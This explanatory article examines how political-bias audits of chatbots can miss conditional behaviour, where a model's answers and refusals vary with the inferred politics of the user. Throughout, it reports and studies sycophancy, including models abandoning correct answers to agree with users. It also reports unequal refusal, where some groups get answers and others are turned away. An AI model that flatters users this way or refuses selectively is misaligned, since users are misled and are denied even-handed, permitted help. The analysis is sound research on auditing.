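# Average-user audits and conditional behaviour: how single-persona tests of language models can miss political bias

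## What a political-bias audit measures

A political-bias audit tests whether a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, favours one side in politics. The auditor sends the model political questions and scores its replies, without needing access to the training data or the code. Academics, AI companies and journalists have all run such audits. The result is usually a single score for each model on a scale from left to right. Most academic audits have put the leading models somewhat left of centre.

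Two papers from 2026 dispute what that number describes. In May, Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* argued that a model has no fixed political position for an audit to measure, because its answers depend partly on who appears to be asking. In September, Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* extended the argument from what a chatbot answers to whether it answers at all, and concluded that audits addressed to an average user miss much of its political behaviour.

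Whether one score is enough to describe a model is an empirical question, because it depends on how much the model's answers vary between users. A single score works well enough for a model that gives nearly the same answer to everyone, and the objection then has little practical importance. But when answers vary widely with the user, the score may describe a conversation that few real users have.

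### Who asks chatbots about politics

About half of US adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February. Politics is a small part of that use, though how small depends on the survey question. Only 13% told Pew that they get news from chatbots. In another Pew survey, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), 8% were using chatbots in October for information about the midterm elections, which were three weeks away. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton researchers at the Algorithms+Elections Project, compares that 8% with a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of US adults said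 they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally.

The broader figures are probably more relevant to judging how much bias audits matter. Most audits test answers on policy issues such as abortion or taxes, and a person can ask a chatbot about abortion without thinking of it as election research. Pew's narrow question also leaves out a lot of exposure that people don't seek out. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

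One in five UK adults reported using a chatbot or an AI search service to find information about the May 2026 local and devolved elections, according to polling by the think tank Demos, covered by Local Government Lawyer. The sample was 2,005 adults, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and 1% of people called AI their main source.

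These minorities are still large in absolute terms. A chatbot composes each reply for one person in private, unlike a newspaper, which prints one text for all its readers, so that anyone can buy a copy and complain about its slant. If a chatbot gives two neighbours different answers, neither is likely to find out.

### From a question to a score

A hypothetical audit asks a language model one question, "Should the law allow abortion?" The auditor decides in advance that 0 means "illegal in all cases" and 10 means "legal in all cases". The auditor then puts the question in a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. The prompt can contain just the question, or it can also include instructions ("reply with one letter") or a sentence about the person asking.

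The model writes its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of likely continuations. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. One reply is a weak basis for a score, so auditors repeat the question. Timoneda, for example, ran 50 conversations for every combination of chatbot, topic and type of user.

The next step is coding, which turns text into numbers. Coding is mechanical for multiple-choice questions. The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that many auditors have used, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Törnberg and Schimmel gave the four possible replies the values +2, +1, −1 and −2. They then multiplied each value by +1 if agreeing with the statement is a right-wing answer or by −1 if it is a left-wing one, so strong agreement with a left-wing statement counts as −2.

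Free-text replies can be scored by a person, but when there are thousands of them, the scorer is usually a judge model, which is another language model that applies a written scoring guide. A reply such as "abortion should be legal in most cases, with limits late in pregnancy" might be scored a 7 or an 8.

Some replies take no position, so auditors have to separate engagement (whether the chatbot takes a position) from stance (what that position is). A reply that takes no position is a refusal, but studies differ on which replies qualify. Some count only an explicit "I can't discuss that". Timoneda also counts a neutral summary of both sides, reasoning that describing two views without endorsing either is different from holding a moderate one.

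How the auditor scores refusals affects the average. Suppose the auditor asks the invented question ten times and gets two refusals and eight answers with scores of 8, 7, 7, 8, 9, 7, 6 and 8. The eight answers average 7.5, but if the auditor records each refusal as a 5, the midpoint, the average drops to 7.0. The gap grows if the model refuses seven times and answers three times, each time with an 8. Leaving the refusals out then gives 8.0, and recording them as 5 gives 5.9. The same ten replies would make the model look like a firm supporter of legal abortion under the first method and close to a centrist under the second.

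Real audits then average again, over dozens or hundreds of questions, and place the result on an ideological scale. Some build the scale from human opinion instead of the questionnaire's own scoring. Törnberg and Schimmel used survey questions that Pew had already asked the public, and measured whether a model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans'. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability would have to move along the ordered answer options, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other.

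Calling a score biased also requires a reference point, and the right one depends on the topic. For abortion, a contested topic with no widely accepted answer, Timoneda set the neutral range at 4 to 6 before collecting any data. Whether human activity causes serious warming is a settled topic because strong evidence supports one answer, so the target was 10 out of 10 and a midpoint answer would count as an error.

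### How information about the user reaches the model

People who use ChatGPT interact with a system, the whole product that a company builds around a trained network (the model), including instructions, filters, search tools and memory. Several parts of the system can carry an identity cue, which is anything in the input that signals the user's politics.

The simplest source of information about a user is the conversation itself. At each turn the model receives the earlier messages along with the new one, so a remark in the first message can affect the reply to the tenth. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is "left" on immigrants and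 refugees. Those remarks were available as context by the time he was weighing the Senate candidates. Johnson also said that ChatGPT had turned him away when he raised politics before. It is unclear from the story why it engaged this time. The product may have changed, or he may have put the request differently.

A system prompt contains instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and can include general rules for handling political questions. The user writes custom instructions, which, as Thurrott notes, shape ChatGPT's responses in every conversation. A user whose custom instructions say "I am a libertarian, keep it short" attaches an identity cue to every later question, including those about abortion.

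Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT can keep explicit "saved memories", and its "Reference chat history" setting lets it use past conversations to personalise later replies. OpenAI has since added a background process, called "dreaming", that combines material from many conversations into one running summary. The company says this process picks up context that occurs naturally in conversation, without any request to remember it. A user can therefore unintentionally supply a political cue months before asking a political question. Switching memory off removes much of this information, but the Algorithms+Elections Project notes that models can often still access the user's full name, rough location and usage data.

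Auditors typically send questions through an API, which lets a program query the model directly. Each question arrives without conversation history, custom instructions or memory. This makes the test controlled and repeatable, but it also removes the main ways a real user's politics could affect the answer.

### Why training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for why a chatbot's answer would move toward the user's views is how developers train it. Access to information about the user does not by itself explain the shift.

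Training begins with a huge body of text, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. The result can write but does not reliably answer: given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about Germany. Developers therefore show it examples of prompts with good replies. After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. In its standard form the reward model assigns each answer a number r, such that the predicted probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

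P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developer then adjusts the chatbot's model so that its answers earn a high r.

A model can learn to agree with users from raters' rankings, without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. For example, a user might say that abortion is wrong and then ask whether the law should allow it. Answer A agrees with the user, and answer B argues for legal abortion. If raters prefer A 55% of the time, perhaps only because it seems more responsive, the formula gives A an advantage of 0.2 in r, and training pushes the model toward A. If the user instead begins by supporting abortion rights, the same habit among raters pushes the model the other way. Raters need to prefer agreeable answers only slightly more often, over enough prompts for the model to generalise the pattern.

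Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people make it their target. Raters' approval stands in for quality, but a model can gain approval without improving the answer. Accommodation is a more neutral term for the shift of an answer toward the user's known or inferred views.

The mechanism is real, but it gives no reason to expect models to accommodate left and right equally, or to accommodate users equally on every topic. Other factors also shape the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish rules for how their models should behave, and the people who rank answers apply such rules alongside their own judgment. Developers can also add filters after training. A company may well suppress agreement on abortion, where one partisan answer can make the news, but allow it on pizza toppings.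 The combined result is a conditional policy, in which the model's engagement and stance depend on the user, the topic and the context. Timoneda calls this a "speech regime" and notes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step in the process produced it.

### Three meanings of "average user"

Critics object to average-user audits, but auditors can mean at least three things by "average user", and the same model can score differently under each.

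Most often the prompt contains the abortion question and no information about the person asking. The model then answers a default user, who is not necessarily typical. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that no wording is guaranteed to be neutral, since every prompt has a form that may itself hint at who is asking. For instance, a bare multiple-choice item looks more like a survey than a chat.

An auditor can instead write a representative persona, a short script for a user who is supposed to stand for the public. Törnberg and Schimmel tried an "ordinary American answering a survey", along with a student doing civics homework and a retiree. Such a persona adds information that the default prompt lacks, and it is still one person. Somebody has to decide what makes an American ordinary. (Some studies use "persona" for a character that the model itself has to play. An instruction to answer as a conservative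 tests imitation, which is a different matter from how the model treats a conservative who asks it something.)

The remaining possibility is a mean over many users. The auditor asks the question as users with different politics, scores each reply and averages the scores. Suppose conservatives get an answer that scores 4 on the abortion scale, moderates get a 6 and liberals get an 8. In a population with 30% conservatives, 40% moderates and 30% liberals, the mean is 6.0. If the chatbot's actual users are 20% conservative, 30% moderate and 50% liberal, the mean is 6.6, even though each group still gets the same answer.

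An average over users needs weights, and census figures may not give the right ones because some groups use chatbots more than others. In the Reuters Institute's data, 17% of the youngest age group used chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use was also higher among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%) than overall (10%).

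## Why an average cannot show how answers depend on the user

Both averages in the abortion example, 6.0 and 6.6, come from the same three answers: 4 for conservatives, 6 for moderates and 8 for liberals. A reader who saw only an average could not recover those answers, or even tell that there was more than one. Timoneda's mostly arithmetical objection to average-user audits generalises this point.

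### A policy instead of a position

An ordinary audit treats a model's politics as a point on a scale. Timoneda treats it as a policy, with the notation

π(e, s, τ | u, t).

The bar means "given". Theterms to its right are the conditions, where u is the political identity that the system infers from the conversation and t is the topic. The terms to its left describe the reply. Engagement, e, is whether the system takes a position, and stance, s, is the position it takes. Transmission, τ (the Greek letter tau), covers any political meaning that a reply carries without an explicit position. The whole expression can be read as the probability of each kind of reply for a given kind of user and topic.

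Transmission can occur even when a chatbot declines to answer a question. A chatbot may decline to say whether abortion should be legal, but word the refusal more sympathetically for one user than for another. It may also decline on abortion and then, when the user asks about guns, give the answer that people with the user's views on abortion tend to favour. An auditor who scores only direct answers to the abortion question would miss both.

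If the user makes no difference, u drops out and the policy becomes π(e, s, τ | t). Timoneda compares this case to a newspaper's editorial policy. At the other extreme, engagement, stance and transmission all change with the user. The closest comparison is discrimination in hiring. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers matching applications under different names and count the replies. An employer who calls back fewer applicants with names that suggest a Black candidate may never write an offensive word, so researchers can find the unequal treatment only by comparing applicants.

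Besides the user and topic, the language and type of question also affect a model's answers. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared eight leading models on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and on real Swiss referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, reach a view similar to Timoneda's from experiments with instructions, and describe political coordinates as "single points on a surface of behavior".

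### Five policies with the same average

Timoneda sorts systems by which users get an answer and by whether the content of that answer depends on the user. This gives five types:

- A **fixed-position** system answers most users and tells them all the same thing.
- An **engager** answers most users, and its stance moves with theirs.
- An **abstainer** declines to take a position for nearly everyone.
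- A **conditional engager** declines most of the time, but the answers it does give follow the user.
- A **selective abstainer** answers some kinds of user much more often than others, whether or not its stance changes.

These are ideal types without exact cutoffs, and one system can be an abstainer on abortion and an engager on pizza.

An average can do little to distinguish between them, as an invented example shows. Suppose five equally large groups of users, from strongly conservative (−2) to strongly liberal (+2), ask a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. The auditor again scores answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and records refusals as 5.

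| Type | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Who gets an answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Everyone | 5 |
| Engager | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Everyone | 5 |
| Abstainer | – | – | – | – | – | Nobody | 5 |
| Conditional engager | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 20% of each group | 5 |
| Selective abstainer | 5 | – | – | – | – | Half of group −2 | 5 |

Strongly conservative users of the engager read that abortion should be illegal in nearly all cases, while strongly liberal users read that it should be legal in nearly all cases. Only the middle fifth of users get an answer that matches the mean. The abstainer gives no user a position. An audit that reports the mean would describe all five systems as perfectly balanced.

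A real system is unlikely to average exactly 5, but it doesn't have to. Timoneda's neutral range on abortion runs from 4 to 6, so an engager that answered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would still pass, with an average of 6.

How much variation an average can hide depends on where it falls on the scale. If five equal groups get answers that average 9 out of 10, no group can be getting less than a 5, because even if four groups get 10s, the fifth gets a 5. An average near the midpoint rules out very little variation, so the objection is most serious for the models that audits describe as balanced, and much weaker for a model with a strong average lean.

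### What happens when a refusal counts as a 5

The slope measures how far the answers move for each step along the user scale. For the engager it is 2, since each group's answer is two points above that of the group before. The conditional engager gives the same answers when it answers, so its slope among those answers is also 2. But suppose the auditor records its refusals as 5. If p is the share of a group that gets an answer and s is the average stance of those answers, the group's recorded mean is

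5 + p(s − 5).

When p is 0.2, the recorded means for the five groups are 4.2, 4.6, 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8. The slope has fallen from 2 to 0.4, so a system that agrees completely with every user appears to answer all of them in almost the same way.

Real data can follow this arithmetic closely. Timoneda ran the abortion analysis with and without counting refusals as 5. DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name, took a position in about a quarter of its answers, and its slope fell from 1.53 to 0.36 when refusals were counted. GPT, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, rarely refused, and its slope fell only from 0.79 to 0.70.

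Scoring refusals at the midpoint can also create a slope. Suppose a system gives the full scientific answer on climate change, a 10, whenever it answers, but refuses half the questions from the two most sceptical groups. Those groups then have means of 7.5 and everyone else has a 10. The slope is 0.75, even though the system never changed its answer. Something like this happened with Gemma, Google's downloadable model, whose climate slope rose from 0.20 to 0.69. The score combines whether the system answers with what it says, so an auditor who has only the score cannot tell which changed.

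A summary of both sides could reasonably be scored at the midpoint, since a reader may well come away with something like a 5, and Timoneda notes that developers evaluate such answers this way. But survey researchers have long had trouble with middle options. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) recounts that people choose them to express mild agreement, because they are undecided, or because they would rather not disclose their view. Abortion is among the most polarising survey topics, and one study that the paper cites found that a middle option reduces a survey's validity on polarising topics, though it improves validity on topics where many people are neutral.

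The size of the problem depends on how often a system refuses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared models' answers under liberal and conservative biographies. With Claude Haiku 5.5, about 78% of the matched comparisons had usable answers. Counting the missing replies as neutral gave a liberal–conservative gap of 0.551, close to the original estimate. If a system refuses 5% or 10% of the time, the refusals probably have little effect on the audit, provided that they don't all occur with one group of users.

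Leaving refusals out avoids the invented 5s but removes the evidence of unequal engagement. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. In one of their two datasets, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Many bias audits delete refusals before scoring, which deletes this difference too. When the researchers put the refusals back, most of their scoring tools rated polite refusals as unbiased, so North Koreans appeared less subject to bias than before. On one word-list measure, the ratio of bias scores for North Koreans to those for Americans fell from 2.16 to 1.95.

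Only one of the three models refused anything, and the groups compared were people described in the prompts, not users. But the explanation that Kashif and colleagues give would apply equally to a comparison of liberal and conservative users. Their tools scored one reply at a time, and unequal refusal is a difference between two sets of replies, so a judge model that scored every reply correctly would still miss it.

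### The average user's answer and the users' average answer

An auditor might use one persona in the political middle to avoid polling many kinds of user. Whether this works depends on how the model's answer changes with the user's politics. Let s(u) be the answer given to a user with politics u. An auditor with one persona measures s(ū), the answer given to a user with average politics ū. An auditor who poses as every user in turn measures the average of all the s(u). These are different quantities, although "average-user audit" could describe either.

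The average user's answer and the average answer across users are the same when the response is a straight line. The engager's answers follow s(u) = 5 + 2u, so the average user (u = 0) gets a 5, and the average over all five groups is also 5. Now take a system that accommodates conservatives and gives everyone else a balanced answer, so that the groups get 1, 3, 5, 5 and 5. The average user still gets a 5, but the average answer is 3.8, outside Timoneda's neutral range. Two auditors could therefore both measure correctly and still disagree. The one who tested the average user would report a neutral system, and the one who averaged the groups' answers would report a system that leans towards restricting abortion.

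The general result is Jensen's inequality. When a curve bends downwards, as it does here, the average of its values is at most its value at the average input. The inequality is reversed for curves that bend upwards.

Political scientists have faced a similar problem in their own statistics. In *Behind the Curve*, Hanmer and Kalkan (2013) examined how researchers interpret models of yes-or-no outcomes such as voting, in which the effect of, say, education depends on a person's other characteristics. Of the articles in three leading journals in 2006 that used such models and related ones, 68% reported the effect for one hypothetical person with average characteristics. Only 1% calculated it for each real person and then averaged the results. Hanmer and Kalkan show that the two methods can give substantively different results, and they recommend the second because researchers want to know about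 a population. They also point out that the average person may not exist. If half of a chatbot's users are strong conservatives and half are strong liberals, their average is a moderate, but an audit with a moderate persona matches none of them.

Refusals make a straight-line relationship between the user's politics and the system's answers less likely, because in any one reply the system either takes a position or doesn't. A system that answers only strong conservatives will always refuse the average user, and an auditor who tests only with that user will conclude that it never takes a position. Timoneda found roughly this pattern in Claude's answers on abortion.

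A prompt with no information about the user can give a different result from both a prompt by an undecided user and an average over groups of users. Timoneda's figures for GPT on Catalan independence use a scale from 0, strongly for unity with Spain, to 10, strongly for independence. With no persona, GPT's answers averaged 6.09. For five groups of users, from strong unionists to strong supporters of independence, they averaged 2.80, 3.09, 5.65 (undecided users), 6.40 and 6.95. The average over the groups is 4.98 if they are equally large. If 4 to 6 counts as neutral, GPT is slightly pro-independence by the no-persona measure and almost exactly neutral by the average over groups. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since the no-persona figure uses only first answers and the others include replies after the user pressed for a direct one. The gap would also make sense if, as Törnberg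 and Schimmel argue, a question with no persona still gives the model hints about who is asking.

### Averaging over topics

Most audits also average over topics, so opposite leans can cancel across topics too. A system that scores 8 on abortion and 2 on policing averages 5, even though it isn't moderate on either topic.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, looked for this in 43 models. They borrow a distinction from research on voters, who can be moderate because they hold mild opinions, no opinions, or strong opinions that offset each other. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that a voter's ideology score measures how often the policies they favour are liberal or conservative, not how moderate those policies are. Someone who wants to ban all abortions and nationalise all hospitals could score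 in the centre. Political scientists disagree about how many voters are like this.

Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to answer 46 policy questions from a large US election survey as though they were voters. The French model Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. An average across topics can therefore mislead, but liberal and conservative answers did not usually cancel out completely, and every model leaned Democratic overall. Across all combinations of model and issue, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

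The paper also codes each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, and reports the variance of each model's answers. With only two values, the variance is always 1 − m², where m is the mean, so it adds no information beyond the size of the mean. The models' typical variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 82% of answers being on one side, whichever topics those answers were about. The breakdown by issue is much better evidence of inconsistency.

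Averaging over topics can also hide accommodation. Suppose a system's answers shift toward the user's views on abortion (5 + 2u, where u is the user's political position) and away from them on gun control (5 − 2u). Each group's average over the two topics is 5. An auditor who reported separate scores for conservatives, moderates and liberals but pooled the topics would find no difference between the groups. To detect the difference, the auditor has to report a score for each user group on each topic.

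### Why developers might choose different policies

This arithmetic leaves open why a company would end up with one policy instead of another. Timoneda's explanation is that a developer has three ways to handle a political question, each with a drawback.

If a model answers directly, someone can quote the answer as the company's position. Because models generate replies at random, a system that gives thousands of acceptable answers will probably also produce a few embarrassing ones. If the model accommodates the user, that user is less likely to complain, but the same product then tells different people different things, which can look like manipulation once somebody notices. Refusing avoids both problems but makes the product less useful, and developers often treat unnecessary refusals as failures.

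The balance between these drawbacks depends on the topic. On a zero-stakes question, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, nobody minds if the chatbot agrees with the user, so Timoneda predicts that every system will be an engager. On a settled question, such as whether humans are causing serious climate change or whether Nazism was evil, the company can defend a firm answer by citing the evidence or a shared moral norm, so Timoneda predicts a fixed position. On contested questions, such as abortion, every option has serious drawbacks, and developers should differ most.

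Developers' policies are likely to differ because their circumstances do. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", while an American company has to worry more about domestic partisan criticism. A partisan answer also hurts a company with hundreds of millions of users more than a small one. Some developers have also stated their aims. xAI, Elon Musk's company, presented its chatbot Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants, so Timoneda expects Grok to accommodate conservatives more than liberals. OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for neutrality, so their systems should treat the two sides alike. A developer's policy may change from one release to the next, because all of these circumstances can change and redoing the last stages of training costs much less than training a new model.

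In Timoneda's theory, developers have a reason to control partisan answers and constant refusals because users can screenshot or complain about them. But a user who gets a refusal can't know that someone with different politics got an answer. Timoneda therefore expects unequal treatment to persist mainly in whom a system answers and in what it transmits indirectly, because a company can follow its own rules about direct answers and still have both problems.

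### Whether these predictions could fail

The pizza prediction could easily fail, because a system might give everyone the same answer or tell everyone that it is a matter of taste. Timoneda could not then argue that a system which holds back on abortion can accommodate users but has been trained or instructed not to. Even if a system does agree with users about pizza, that is only partial evidence for this argument. "Should pineapple go on pizza?" is partly a question about what the user likes, so a user who has just said they hate it has supplied relevant information. A user's opposition to abortion is not relevant in the same way to what the law should be.

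There are stronger reasons to doubt the prediction about settled topics. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which models deferred to users on questions that have correct answers. In one, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, and in 14.7% they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. In another, a simple statement of the user's opinion led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families). These studies date from 2025, and newer models may do better, but the results show that models can abandon an answer even when the evidence for it is strong.

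The cost theory can explain this if its claim is narrowed. On this reading, systems should hold firm where giving way would embarrass the company. A chatbot that defends Nazism makes the news, unlike a wrong answer to one person's algebra question. Far fewer topics meet this condition than count as "settled", and even climate change may not meet it everywhere. In Timoneda's own experiment, most systems held to the scientific consensus with every user, but Grok gave sceptics weaker answers and Gemma often declined to answer them.

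For contested topics, Timoneda's main prediction is hard to contradict. Timoneda expects systems to differ but, for most developers, does not predict which type each system will be. With six systems and five types, almost any result would show some differences. The expectations about stated aims are more specific. But if OpenAI's or Anthropic's system treats the two sides unequally, Timoneda can count that against the company's claim to neutrality instead of against the theory.

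Nobody has measured the costs independently either. Timoneda infers them from the topic and the company's circumstances, and other causes would produce much the same pattern. The text that models learn from is far more one-sided about Nazism than about abortion, so a model might keep its position on Nazism and shift on abortion even if no developer had weighed the costs. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has the same limitation. It found that widely used models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression, as one would expect if legal risk shaped the answers. But the Board concedes that it "cannot determine the causes", as a commentary from the American think tank AEI points out. The cost theory is a plausible explanation for why policies differ by topic, but the case against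 relying on averages doesn't depend on it.

### When an average is enough

If a system takes the same position on a topic with every user, the mean is that position and fully describes the system's stance.

An average can also be the right number for measuring the net effect on a population, even when the answers vary by user. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot pushes the electorate as a whole toward legal abortion should average over its users, weighting each group by its share of them. The engager's mean of 5 is informative for this purpose because its effects on conservatives and liberals cancel. The same mean is useless for assessing polarisation, because each group is hearing its own view repeated.

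Even the net-effect calculation assumes that answers influence people, and that a one-point difference in the answer influences everyone equally. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed an issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward its position when the researchers had told it to argue for one side. The researchers detected no effect when the model answered naturally.

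The examples with five groups show that averages can mislead, but not that they do so for any actual system. Whether an audit can find out depends largely on its design. Bućan and colleagues kept the questions the same and told seven models to adopt various ideologies. The assigned ideology explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while differences between models explained less than 3%. They contrast this with a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona the same and varied the questionnaire, where differences between models explained more than 90%. The 88% and 93% are high partly because Bućan and colleagues chose ideologies, from moderate to hardline, that spanned the political range. The models were also playing a role, not responding to a user's politics. But the contrast still applies to average-user audits. An auditor who asks every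 question as the same user cannot measure variation between users, so the results will look the same whether or not the system treats people differently.

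## Audits that ask every question as one default user

Most published audits ask every question as the same unspecified user, and they mostly find that leading models lean somewhat to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel, who criticise this design, used it themselves before testing other kinds of user. With the default prompt from earlier audits, they put three standard sets of questions to six models: the Political Compass Test, 25 items from Pew's political typology and 1,540 items from Pew's American Trends Panel. All six models leaned left on all three sets.

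### From early questionnaires to 26 models

The best-known early audits date from 2023 and 2024. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' expressed opinions with those of US demographic groups. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, the models often gave the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresented others. Motoki and colleagues (2024) found a left lean in ChatGPT on US, Brazilian and British questionnaires, and Rozado (2024) found one across 24 models. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler reviews this literature and names training on human feedback as the likely cause, because Santurkar's team found that this training moved models' opinions toward those of liberal, higher-income people.

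More recent audits cover more models and repeat each test. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires, ten times each. They entered the answers on the official websites, so each model got the score that a person with the same answers would get. The Political Compass scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. On average, all 26 models came out left on economics, and all but Cohere's Command R came out libertarian on social questions.

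This audit is the source of the figure of over 90% that Bućan and colleagues contrast with their own. It compares differences between models with differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, so it shows only that a model gives much the same answers when someone repeats the test exactly.

The "left" part of the result is also better supported than the "libertarian" part. SapplyValues, another of the three questionnaires, scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. On its authority axis, 21 of the 26 models fell on the authoritarian side, usually by a small margin. Sakhawat and colleagues found almost no correlation between that axis and the Political Compass's social axis (0.05), but a fairly strong one between the social axis and cultural progressivism (−0.64). They conclude that the Political Compass mostly measures progressive cultural views in language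 models. Economic results can also differ between questionnaires. xAI's Grok 4 was just left of centre on the Political Compass and right of centre on SapplyValues.

The prompt in this audit described the task as a standardised test "for academic research purposes". If models infer who is asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel argue, that phrase is a cue. The prompt also required a rating with no explanation, and on the two questionnaires with a neutral option it instructed the model not to use neutrality as a default.

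Few people use chatbots this way, as some of the researchers who report a left lean acknowledge. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) concedes that forced-choice tests have limited validity outside the test, and adds three methods based on longer texts written by the models. He measured whether the models' vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. He also had a judge model label their policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rate how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. All three methods, like the political-orientation tests, showed a left lean in the chat models.

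Agreement between four methods is better evidence than repeating one method, because a flaw in the multiple-choice format can't explain a lean in free text. But each method has its own problems. Rozado notes that typical Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". Two of the four also rely on the same judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

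How far the models lean is less certain. According to Barmettler, *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that the Political Compass exaggerates the lean compared with a measure based on political theory.

### Thirty words or fewer

The argument over forced answers became public in June 2026, when The Washington Post tested six chatbots on 30 political questions. The Post sorted each reply by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its replies, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", did so in 50%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%.

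The Post had told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic reran the test on two of the models and removed these conditions step by step. With the original instructions the results were similar to the Post's. The share of replies with only left-leaning arguments then fell at every step:

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
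| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the extra instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row changes the questions as well as the instructions. The Post had asked, for example, whether the US should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This rule is reasonable, but the first three rows are better evidence of how the instructions affect the results, because the questions stay the same.

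A reply can also mention both sides and still favour one. When the critic had newer models rescore the replies from the last row, 73% of GPT-5.5's replies showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. 30% of Claude's replies showed some preference for the left, and all of them gave right-leaning arguments serious consideration. So the realistic conditions made the lean much milder but didn't remove it.

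The two tests mostly measure different things. A 30-word limit leaves little room for more than a position, so it shows which side the model picks when it has to. Without the limit, a model can present both sides and avoid choosing, and most users will only see that kind of answer. In Timoneda's framework, the short format raises engagement and then measures stance. An auditor should drop the word limit to find out what users read, but has some reason to keep it to find out which way a model would lean if pressed.

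### When people are the judges

In all of these audits, the auditor or a judge model decides what counts as left-leaning. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public instead. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how they collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies and had US respondents judge the answers' slant. Respondents compared anonymised answers head to head, and 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, an average of 18 each, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

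On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The Democrats' perceptions are useful evidence against the idea that the lean comes from how researchers code answers, because Democrats have no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The method is also good for testing a remedy. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant, and Republicans' perceptions changed the most.

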